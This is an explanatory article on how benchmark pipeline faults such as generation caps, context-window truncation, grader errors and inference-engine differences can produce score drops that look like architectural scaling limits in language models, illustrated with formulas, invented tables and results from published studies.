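# How evaluation errors can look like architectural scaling limits in language models

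## How a score is produced and what a scaling limit would be

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Researchers measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with known answers, and report the share of items it gets right. To find where an ability runs out, they run a sweep, a series of evaluations in which one quantity, such as input length or problem size, grows step by step. The plotted scores often show a cliff, a sharp drop between neighbouring points. Some cliffs reflect an architectural limit, meaning a failure that follows from the model's design (its attention or memory mechanism, for example) and that better training of the same design would not remove. Others are artefacts, features of the curve caused by the evaluation, but readers tend to take these for architectural limits too. "Scaling" here refers to the growth of the input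 or the problem, not of the model.

### Tokens, context windows and memory

Models process text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Each model family splits text differently, so a document's length in tokens depends on the model. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found in *LEAPS*, a benchmark for long inputs, that 512,000 tokens by one model's count often came to more than 600,000 by another's.

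The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model or its server allows. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the company's current models have windows of up to a million tokens and can generate up to 128,000 in one request. Any reasoning a model writes before its answer also counts toward the window.

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier text. A transformer keeps a separate record of every past token and weighs all of those records by relevance for each new token, so the store of records grows with the text. A recurrent model folds all earlier text into a state of fixed size. Long texts then take less memory and computation, but the model can no longer look up an individual past token directly, as Tan, Shen and colleagues point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*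 (2026). Many recent models are hybrids that combine the two designs. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026).

The two most common sweeps in the literature vary context length and problem size. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied context length in *ATLAS*, testing 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens and roughly doubling the length at each step. *ZebraLogic* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "scaling limits", varied the size of logic puzzles. Llama-3.1-405B solved 22.5% of the medium puzzles, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. Newer models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic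 inputs at 128,000 tokens, made the questions harder along several axes, and found that the performance of models such as GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 "uniformly crashes". A study can also vary length and problem size together unintentionally, since a puzzle with more steps usually takes more text to state.

### One item on its way to the curve

In a cup game of the kind Yen and colleagues used, balls lie under cups, the text lists swaps one after another, and the model has to state where the balls end up.

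The harness is the software that builds prompts, calls the model, collects outputs and computes scores. It first wraps each test item in instructions, and evaluators do this differently even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found that the libraries differed in prompt wording and in how much randomness they allowed in the model's output. When the group tried different prompts and randomness settings on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance on a test of this size.

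The prompt then goes to an inference engine, the software that runs the model's weights to produce text. Engines round numbers differently and have different default settings, and because each token depends on the ones before it, one changed token can change the rest of the answer. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines and tested five against a reference implementation, with the weights, prompts and hardware held fixed. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics in the reference implementation and 61.9% in the lowest-scoring engine. For a larger model on the same test, scores differed by at most a tenth of a point across all the engines.

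Many evaluators send the prompt to a commercial provider instead of running the model themselves. When Epoch AI did this, it got rate-limit errors, empty replies, and answers that were cut off because the provider's output limit was lower than advertised.

The engine stops when the model emits an end marker or when the output reaches the generation cap, the largest number of new tokens the harness allows for one answer. An extractor, often a short pattern-matching rule, then picks the final answer out of the text. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether that answer is correct. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this step the "Key Problem". It is difficult because one answer can be worded in many ways ("cup 3", "the third cup from the left"), and the best automatic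 tools for recognising that two wordings match are the language models under test.

Finally, the harness turns the verdicts into ones and zeros and averages them over all items at that length to give one point on the curve. The average may be based on few items (50 per dataset in Yen and colleagues' comparison of commercial models at 512,000 tokens), and researchers seldom report its uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

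A zero for the cup item might therefore mean that the model lost track of a ball, or that something went wrong at any point along this route. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models and found that, of 5,823 failed runs, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% ran into the output limit and 0.1% were harness errors. A careful setup can evidently keep measurement failures to a small share. But the cut-off answers came mainly from a few smaller models that reasoned at great length, and a low average doesn't rule out a high rate at the far end of a sweep, where long reasoning is most likely.

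### Three claims of rising strength

People use one curve to support three quite different statements.

The claim that a score fell at a certain point is a statement about numbers. It requires enough items on both sides of the drop to rule out chance, the same settings at both points, and a clear account of what was not measured between them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a small model solved 30 of 30 tracking problems at 2,000 tokens and 9 of 30 at 16,000. He reports no score between those lengths, so he places the decline somewhere in that range and names no exact threshold.

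The claim that the model gets worse as this quantity grows needs evidence that the pipeline treated short and long items alike: the whole input arrived, the answer had room to finish, and the grader was equally accurate on both. The *ATLAS* results show how a clear drop in score can fail to support that claim. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.4 at 128,000 tokens and 54.4 at 256,000. But Anthropic gives that model a window of 200,000 tokens, and the *ATLAS* harness cuts the middle out of any input that exceeds a model's advertised window, so at 256,000 tokens the model was answering questions about incomplete texts. Huang and colleagues warn that scores beyond 128,000 tokens "conflate genuine long-context weakness with context-window overflow". The model may well have weakened too, but the two scores cannot show by how much.

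The claim that *the architecture cannot do better* covers every model anyone could train on the same design, so a curve from one trained model cannot establish it. Establishing it requires a mathematical proof, or experiments that change the architecture and hold the rest fixed. Researchers dispute whether the "accuracy collapse" of reasoning models on large puzzles is evidence of such a limit.

*Repeat After Me* (2024) proves such a limit for state space models, a family of recurrent models. They cannot copy arbitrarily long strings unless their state grows in proportion to the string's length, because a state of fixed size can take only a limited number of values, and there are more possible long strings than values. By contrast, a small transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size.

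Transformers have a different weakness, which the cup game exposes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of processing steps per token. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that if a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory holds, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the hardest forms of state tracking, including the cup game, at every input length. Hybrids can represent such problems.

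The theorem rules out success at all lengths, but it does not predict a sudden drop at a particular length, such as 128,000 tokens. It also applies only to models that answer directly. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a transformer can compute far more when it is allowed to write out intermediate steps, and that how much more depends on the number of steps. A harness with a tight generation cap removes those steps. The resulting failure is real, but it shows what the model does under that cap, and a different setting might remove it.

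A laboratory that attributes a harness fault to attention may redesign the wrong component, and a forecaster who mistakes an evaluation error for a scaling limit will expect too little of the next models. Benchmark results also affect research funding. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) recounts how poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped bring on a long slump in AI funding.

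In safety work, an assessor may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do a dangerous long task. Safety tests are no more reliable than other tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), one answer-parsing rule caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points. In another of the paper's tests, no model ever chose the option "unknown", which looked like severe bias until the researchers found that the prompts omitted the answer options. The opposite mistake can also cause harm, since someone who dismisses a real decline as an evaluation error may give a model documents it cannot handle.

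### Splitting the score into its parts

A short formula keeps the possible causes apart. Let x be the quantity that the sweep varies and S(x) the expected score:

S(x) = r(x) [ a(x)(1 − f(x)) + (1 − a(x)) g(x) ]

The graded fraction r is the share of attempted runs that finished and reached a working grader. All other runs score zero. The true accuracy among graded runs is a. The grader marks a share f of correct answers as wrong (false rejection) and a share g of wrong answers as correct (false acceptance). An answer that hits the generation cap before its conclusion counts as unfinished and lowers r.

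The graded fraction is easy to overlook because an ungraded run can produce a zero that looks like an ordinary score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) lists a grader that never ran among several faults that "looked like ordinary results". Epoch AI deliberately counted provider errors as failed answers when it compared providers, but notes that it does not do so for its published scores.

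Suppose first that r, f and g stay the same along the sweep. The formula then rearranges to

S = r g + r(1 − f − g) a

which is a straight line in a. The term r g shifts the curve and the factor r(1 − f − g) compresses it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same line for the case where every run gets a grade. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.3, a true accuracy of 90% shows up as 84%, and a true 20% as 42%. The relation is older than language models: *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the matching correction to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 published a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

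The compressing factor is never larger than 1, so constant errors can make a real cliff look shallower but cannot create one. If f + g exceeded 1, the grader would be worse than chance and the curve would be inverted. A false cliff can appear only if at least one of r, f and g changes with x. In the invented sweep below, true accuracy falls by two points per step. The middle column keeps r = 0.95, f = 0.10 and g = 0.05 throughout, and the last two columns each change one value at the final length.

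| Input length (tokens) | True accuracy | Score, constant errors | Score, r falls to 0.50 at the end | Score, f rises to 0.50 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 90% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16,000 | 88% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 32,000 | 86% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 64,000 | 84% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| 128,000 | 82% | 71.0% | 37.4% | 39.8% |

If the error rate is the same at every length, a true decline of eight points is measured as six and a half. But a true loss of two points is measured as a drop of more than thirty if half the runs fail at the last length, or if the grader rejects half the correct answers there.

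False acceptance distorts the score most when true accuracy is low. A crude grader that passes any response mentioning the right cup will pass many wrong answers when there are three cups, but very few when there are thirty. If true accuracy is 20% at both sizes, every run gets a grade, f is 0.10, and g drops from 0.40 to 0.05, the score falls from 50% to 22% even though the model has not changed.

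In the formula, a is the model's accuracy on the prompt it received, as run by a particular inference engine. If a harness cuts long inputs, a falls and the loss is counted as the model's. Accuracy is also measured only on graded runs, so if the hardest items are the ones that crash, the remaining items are easier and a is too high. Some evaluators drop failed runs from the average instead of scoring them zero, as Yen and colleagues did with refusals (under 4% of samples). This removes the factor r but does not correct the selection effect.

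The formula also assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, but the choice of metric can change a curve's shape. S is an expected value, and measured scores vary around it. With 50 items and a true score of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. Finally, the mix of items may change along the sweep. The code tasks in *ATLAS* start at 32,000 tokens because its makers could not meaningfully shrink a software repository below that, so its averages at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens cover a different set of tasks from its other averages.

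## Answers cut off by an output limit

Evaluators set a generation cap so that a runaway answer cannot use unlimited time and money. A fixed cap produces a cliff when answers get longer along the sweep. In the cup game, a model that writes one line per swap writes ten times as much for 200 swaps as for 20. An answer that reaches the cap usually breaks off before the working is finished, so the extractor finds no final answer or picks up an intermediate number, and the harness scores the item as wrong. Some caps are too low from the start. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a companion to Verma's book on inference, notes that evaluators often copy these caps from tests of models that don't reason before answering.

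Input and output share the context window, so longer inputs in a context-length sweep can also leave less room for an answer, even if no setting changes. An input of 128,000 tokens in a window of 131,000 leaves 3,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together.

### Where the fall appears

Answers to equally hard problems vary in length, so as problems grow, the output limit cuts off a few answers at first and most of them later. Measured accuracy should fall fastest where the typical answer length passes the limit. In the invented example below, the median answer takes 250 tokens per unit of problem size, and about two-thirds of answers are between 0.7 and 1.4 times the median length. The model solves 90% of problems at every size when its answers aren't cut off.

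| Problem size | Median answer (tokens) | Score, cap of 4,000 | Score, cap of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 88% | 90% |
| 16 | 4,000 | 45% | 88% |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2% | 45% |
| 64 | 16,000 | 0% | 2% |

Doubling the output limit moves the whole drop in accuracy down one row. If the model were losing track of its input, the drop would stay where it was. How far the drop should move depends on how quickly answers lengthen. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so doubling the limit makes room for only one more disk. A drop that has barely moved may therefore still come from the limit.

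Real answers do get long enough for an output limit to matter. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with the same cap of 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of answers hit the cap on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but up to 11% did on AIME, a harder high-school contest, where the reasoning models hit it most often.

### Varying only the cap

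Verma measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test items of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. He changed only the output limit between runs.

| Cap (tokens) | Correct | Answers that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
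| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the rise comes between 128 and 512 tokens, which fits the model's average answer length of about 290 tokens when it has room to spare. A cap of 8 tokens is unrealistically low for an arithmetic test, but a cap of several thousand can be just as restrictive for a problem that needs long working.

Verma compared output caps of 256 and 1,024 on 512 of the problems. With the higher cap, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. Random variation between runs would normally produce some changes in both directions.

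Accuracy is flat above an output limit of 1,024 tokens. In a second sweep, it was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed only seven final answers, none from wrong to right, and lengthened the average answer by three tokens. The remaining errors must come from the model, or from the extractor and grader.

Verma also ran the model at 256 tokens with its visible reasoning switched on. The reasoning used all 256 tokens in every run, leaving no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%, against 51.55% at the same cap in the main sweep. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that reasoning makes the model much worse at arithmetic. The 8.4% probably comes from correct numbers that the extractor happened to find in unfinished reasoning. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) got 18.0% from the same model, cap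 and test, with an extractor that tried several ways to recover a number from a cut-off answer.

Nie and colleagues express the score at a cap of b tokens as a weighted average:

score(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

A model's score under a cap of b tokens is F(b)α_c + (1 − F(b))α_t, where F(b) is the share of answers that finish within the cap, α_c is the accuracy of the finished answers, and α_t is the accuracy of the cut-off ones. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning-mode answers finished, and 99.0% of those were right, compared with 31.8% of the cut-off answers. The formula gives 56.9%, the observed score. This match is guaranteed because the formula only splits an average in two, so prediction is a better test. Estimates from random samples of 50 problems predicted the scores at different caps with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

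A fixed cap can also make a stronger model look weaker. At 512 tokens in reasoning mode, a 27-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3.5 family scored 18.4%, compared with 56.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model wrote longer reasoning, and only 0.7% of its answers finished. With reasoning off, it scored 95.5%.

### Cap effects in real sweeps

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) evaluated GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on adding pairs of binary numbers with 8 to 128 digits, using 128 sums at each size. Depending on the format of the sums, 3% to 25% of responses reached the output limit. This happened most often at intermediate sizes, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers got longer. If the tests had stopped at an intermediate size, the results could easily have shown a sharp drop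 in accuracy.

Leaving out the cut-off responses would raise accuracy at intermediate sizes by up to 58 percentage points. This could overstate accuracy, because the sums with cut-off responses may also be harder for the model. The researchers' overall verdict on the model was the same either way, because it depended on the score at 128 digits.

In a context-length sweep, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well models count matching records in long texts. With one record to find in 100,000 tokens, a Qwen model was right in 22 of 30 runs without reasoning and in only 14 of 30 with it. Of the 16 failures with reasoning, 12 had hit a cap of 4,096 tokens. Nine of those 12 outputs contained repeated phrases, so a higher cap may not have helped them. The other three were still listing material when they reached the cap.

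### A higher limit that changed nothing

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested whether truncation was lowering the accuracy of models that give long answers. They trained many versions of small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and penalised long outputs to different degrees. Across these versions, accuracy rose with average output length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The evaluations allowed 32,000 tokens, so the longest answers might have been cut off. The researchers therefore repeated the test at 64,000 tokens for one family of versions, all trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The decline remained, and the truncation rate (the share of answers that hit the limit) barely changed.

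This rules out the simplest explanation, that the long answers needed 40,000 or 50,000 tokens. If they had, many of them would have finished under the higher limit and the truncation rate would have dropped. Nohara and colleagues conclude that truncation does not cause the decline, but the control doesn't fully support that. An answer still running at 64,000 tokens counts as a failure under both limits, so unfinished answers could still account for part of the loss. Comparing accuracy among only the finished answers would help settle this.

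They offer another explanation. When they sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct on more problems as outputs lengthened, but individual answers varied more widely around it. Unfinished outputs could account for some of that variation, since they contain no answer that could match the others. The control also covers only one small base model. It compares separately trained versions by their average output length, so it isn't direct evidence about experiments that vary input length or problem size.

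A model that repeats itself endlessly will reach any output limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted an answer as looping if it repeated a long phrase at least 20 times. On AIME problems, with the randomness in word choice turned off, the model that Nohara and colleagues started from looped in 76% of its answers. Most models looped more often on harder problems. Another small model, for example, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. A test across difficulty levels could therefore show a sharp drop in accuracy that raising the output limit would not remove.

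Looping is a real failure of the model under those settings, but it is weak evidence of an architectural limit. Pipis and colleagues mainly blame imperfect learning, because small models looped far more than the larger models they were trained to imitate. But they also found, in small experiments, that transformers tend to repeat their own earlier mistakes. Nohara and colleagues sampled with some randomness, which removes most loops, so repetition is a plausible but unproven cause of their unfinished answers.

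*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) reports results on 200 AIME problems for a 7-billion-parameter relative of that model. The reasoning ended within 10,000 tokens in 56.5% of runs, and 96.5% of those answers were correct, compared with 11.5% in the runs that did not finish. Among the hardest third of problems, all 18 finished answers were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. A plot of this model's score against difficulty would therefore largely show how often it finishes. The paper describes the unfinished runs as never terminating, but they were cut off at 10,000 tokens and might have ended later. The runs also used no randomness, the setting in which loops are most common.

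*Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over long texts, gave the small model Qwen-3-4B up to 256,000 output tokens. The model almost always used them all on reasoning, gave no answer, and scored near zero on the synthetic tasks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar trouble with small Qwen models. Its evaluation used an engine setting that ends the reasoning after 32,000 tokens and makes the model move on to its answer. This kind of limit can raise a score because it leaves room for the answer, whereas an ordinary cap ends the whole output.

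### Models that stop early on their own

An answer can also break off long before it reaches the output limit. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, gave several reasoning models further training on chemistry answers that contained no separate reasoning. After one form of this training, 55.1% of Olmo-3-7B's responses on GSM8K ended with the reasoning incomplete, but only 0.4% of all responses had reached the 32,768-token limit. In nearly every incomplete response, the model had emitted its end marker too soon. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of the same model's responses were incomplete, and almost all of those had reached the limit. A higher limit might help some of the chemistry answers but almost none of the arithmetic ones.

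To tell the two apart, a harness has to store the engine's reason for stopping. The absence of a final answer is not enough.

Models may also finish their answers within the output limit but write less reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed olympiad problems in long inputs and other altered contexts. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems, and their scores fell by 9% to 15%. Scores in a context-length sweep could decline for this reason even if no answers were cut off at any length. The decline would be real model behaviour, though better training might well change it.

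### When a limited budget is fair

Every token takes time and costs money, and Nie and colleagues argue that evaluators should test models at the output cap a service will use. If that cap is 512 tokens, the sensible response is to turn reasoning off, because 56.9% is the correct estimate of how Qwen3-8B will perform in reasoning mode, though it is a poor measure of whether the model can do arithmetic.

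A model's score under a 512-token cap is a poor guide to what its architecture can do in 512 tokens, because a model that is cut off had no chance to plan for the limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered the cap on Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. The model's average score on four sets of reasoning problems fell from 62.4 to 31.9, and 93.3% of its answers hit the cap. Versions of the same model trained to reason concisely also used about 2,000 tokens but scored 61.0 and 62.3, so the architecture can evidently come close to the original score within that budget.

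Giving every model the same output limit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), a study of competitive programming, Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models scored lower than Qwen at shorter lengths but kept improving up to their own limits and overtook it. Because the ranking depends on the output limit the evaluator chooses, a plot of score against output limit is more informative than a score at a single limit.

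Current models also differ in whether they reach an output limit. *GVS5H* (2026) capped output at 128,000 tokens on coding problems, and two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached the cap in 500 single-call runs each. Qwen3.8-27B reached it, and gained 3.2 points when the cap rose to 250,000.

### Checking a curve for truncation

The basic check is to record the truncation rate at every point of the sweep and rerun the affected points with a higher cap. Verma recommends raising the cap on a separate set of items until truncation is near zero and the score has levelled off, then reporting the cap, the typical and extreme answer lengths, the truncation rate and the stopping conditions. Those items should include the sweep's longest or hardest ones, because a cap that is high enough at the start of the sweep may be far too low by the end.

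If the truncation rate drops in the rerun with a higher output limit and the score recovers, the original limit caused at least the recovered part of the drop in score. If the rate stays high, the outputs either need an even higher limit or would never end. If the rate was already near zero in the original run, something other than truncation caused the drop.

Truncation may also be harmless. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised an output cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which cut the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2% but hardly changed which problems counted as hard. The lists of hard problems at the two caps overlapped by 90%, similar to the 88% overlap between two runs at the same cap.

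Where a rerun costs too much, a rough calculation can indicate whether truncation matters. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and complete answers. If 5% of answers hit the cap and their pass rate is 60 points lower, truncation accounts for about 3 points, assuming the cut-off answers would otherwise have done as well as the rest. A 30-point drop would need another explanation. The paper's largest effect, 10 points, came from a model that got stuck producing endless accent marks, so the paper classes it as a model failure.

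Comparing results question by question can help show whether cut-off answers explain a drop in accuracy. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) tested an adjustment that makes models reason more, increasing its strength in steps. At the last step, one model, MiniCPM4.1-8B, fell from 46.1% to 42.1% accuracy, while the share of its runs that hit a cap of 63,488 tokens rose from 4.9% to 14.0%. On questions where no run hit the cap, accuracy was the same at the last two steps, so the whole drop came from questions with at least one cut-off run. However, those questions were also harder, and only a rerun with a higher cap could show whether the model was close to an answer.

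The cut-off outputs give a good indication of whether a higher limit would help. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) sorts them into exact loops, looser loops, and text in which the model was still correcting itself when it reached the limit. A higher limit is most likely to help the last group.

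## Inputs altered before the model answers

Evaluation settings can change a model's input as well as cut off its output. When the input changes, the model answers a different prompt from the one the evaluator wrote. Many of the settings that change the input matter only when it is long.

### How a prompt changes on the way

People often start an inference engine with a smaller context window than the model supports, because a large window takes more memory. When a prompt exceeds that window, some engines return an error and others cut the prompt without warning. Cutting the start can remove the instructions, and cutting the end can remove the question. Harnesses for long-context tests often cut the middle, which keeps both but may delete the passage that holds the answer. Only prompts longer than the window are cut, so the damage begins at one particular length.

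A document can also contain more tokens than its benchmark label indicates. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,500 questions about real English and Chinese documents, measures length with the Qwen tokenizer and accepts documents within 20% of each target length. A document labelled 128,000 tokens can therefore have up to about 154,000 by Qwen's count, and more or fewer by another model's. Some of these documents overflow a 128,000-token window despite their label.

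Incorrect position settings can also look like a scaling limit. A transformer uses position numbers to represent where each token sits in the text, and its training covers positions only up to a certain length. Developers can extend that range by rescaling the numbers. Chen and colleagues list the original Qwen3 models at 32,000 tokens natively and 128,000 with YaRN, one such rescaling method. With YaRN off, a 64,000-token prompt either exceeds the context window or uses position numbers that were absent from training. Either problem could cause a sharp drop in performance just past 32,000 tokens that a change of settings would remove.

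Chat models also need special markers around each message, which a chat template adds. Epoch AI names outdated templates as one reason the same model scores differently across providers. Settings can go missing too. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of effort. Faults like these tend to lower scores on short and long prompts alike.

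### Cutting the answer or cutting the padding

In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) measured how much damage shortening a prompt does by itself. He gave four models the same samples at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of their full length, shortening them in two ways. The blind method removed the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained. The selective method removed only text irrelevant to the answer.

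Arjmandi used two main benchmarks. BABILong scatters short factual sentences about who went where and who carried what through the text of old books. Arjmandi drew 240 samples of up to 32,000 tokens from it, and the selective method kept every factual sentence and shortened the book text. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of links in a network and must search outward from one point. Arjmandi used 50 samples, and the selective method dropped only links that the search could never reach. The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the full prompt and a quarter of it.

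| Model | BABILong, blind | BABILong, selective | GraphWalks, blind | GraphWalks, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.138 | +0.083 | −0.352 | +0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.175 | +0.104 | −0.427 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.433 | +0.008 | −0.407 | −0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.613 | +0.017 | −0.397 | +0.040 |

All eight drops under blind cutting are statistically significant. Under selective cutting, only Haiku's and Sonnet's gains on BABILong are significant. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had the largest drop on BABILong, from 0.921 to 0.308, because it started with the highest score. Haiku fell from 0.196 to 0.058.

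The blind method often destroyed the information that the questions were about. All the factual sentences survived in only 7.9% of BABILong samples shortened to three-quarters of their length, 2.1% at half length and 0.8% at a quarter. In GraphWalks, the correct answer could still be worked out from 26% of the quarter-length prompts.

A harness that cuts inputs to fit a fixed window removes a larger share of longer inputs. At twice the window's length, the model receives half of each input, and at four times, it receives a quarter. GPT-5.5's BABILong scores under blind cutting were 0.921, 0.700, 0.537 and 0.308. Plotted against input length, these scores would suggest that the model gets steadily worse beyond its window. Under selective cutting, its scores stayed between 0.904 and 0.950.

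The survival figures for BABILong somewhat overstate the damage. They count only samples that kept every fact, but a question may need just one or two, and a model can also guess among the six possible locations. GPT-5.5 still got 31% right when prompts were cut to a quarter of their length. The two methods also did not always shorten prompts equally, because a quarter of the BABILong samples contain no book text for the selective method to remove. Haiku's score of 0.196 on uncut prompts is suspiciously low. The grader required an exact match on the first line of the answer, so some of Haiku's failures, and some of its gain, may be due to formatting.

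Irrelevant text is also harder to identify in a conversation. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can reproduce a specific earlier reply, Sonnet's score fell by 0.655 under blind cutting and still fell by a significant 0.112 under selective cutting. Arjmandi suggests the model was using surrounding turns that his method had classed as irrelevant.

As a negative control, Arjmandi used counting questions from *Oolong*, such as which label occurs most often in a list. Every item contributes to the answer, so no item is irrelevant, and he recomputed the correct answer from the items still in the prompt. Across three Claude models and 110 samples, with the prompt cut to a quarter of its length, accuracy changed by between −0.055 and +0.027, and none of the changes was significant. He writes that removing items damages accuracy however it is done, but these results don't show any damage. They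 suggest that a cut does little harm when the answer key matches the remaining text, although for two of the models the margins of error include a loss of more than ten points.

The experiment also doesn't show that length is harmless. On a BABILong task that requires combining two facts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.90 with no book text and 0.40 in 32,000-token samples. Selectively cutting the long samples to a quarter of their length did not raise the score (0.35). Each score comes from only 20 samples, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.40 is wide, and blind cutting cannot explain it.

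### Drops near the edge of the window

Claude Opus 4.5's *ATLAS* score falls from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000. The harness truncates overlong inputs, which would by itself produce a drop of about this size. The model's window is 200,000 tokens, so it can receive at most 78% of a 256,000-token input. If each question depended on one passage at a random position, and the model otherwise performed as well as it did at 128,000 tokens, its score would fall to about 52. This estimate is rough because the tasks vary and part of the *ATLAS* score does not depend on length, but truncation is still the most likely main cause of the drop.

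The losses on individual tasks fit that explanation. When Huang and colleagues extended the range of lengths from 128,000 to a million tokens, Opus 4.5 lost 78.7% of its question-answering score but only 31.1% of its reasoning score. The question-answering task requires the model to identify a full set of relevant passages, so one missing passage can make it fail the whole item. But the pattern would be the same if the model were simply worse at this task at long lengths.

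GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 30.1 to 7.0 over the same step. Chen and colleagues list a window of 198,000 tokens for its predecessor, GLM-4.6. If GLM-4.7's window is similar, the same calculation predicts a score of about 23, and even a window of 128,000 would give about 15. The *ATLAS* score may exaggerate the drop because it is a harmonic mean, which one very low component drags down. But overflow probably doesn't fully explain the drop, and the model or the software serving it may have broken down on very long inputs.

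Huang and colleagues defend cutting inputs to fit the context window because the score then reflects "the model's actual capability under its context-length constraint". That is reasonable for someone choosing a product, although a user with an oversized document could pick which parts to send. But it is a poor way to measure how a model's use of text declines with length. *ATLAS* gives more weight to wider intervals between lengths. About three-quarters of the weight in its million-token summary falls between 256,000 and a million tokens, where the harness cuts every input to a model with a 200,000-token window.

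In a more direct comparison from LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues ran GLM-4.6 without reasoning on the same documents twice, cutting inputs to 190,000 tokens in one run and 120,000 in the other.

| Input limit | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 tokens | 53.74 | 50.76 | 51.93 | 45.60 | 37.73 | 2.55 |
| 120,000 tokens | 53.98 | 49.88 | 52.26 | 46.18 | 38.68 | 34.14 |

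On the longest documents, the score rose from 2.55 to 34.14 when the model received less of the text, so missing text cannot explain the lower score. Random guessing should also score higher than 2.55, because four of the 25 task types are multiple choice, and guessing among four options on those would add about 4 points to the total. Many of the outputs must therefore have contained no usable answer.

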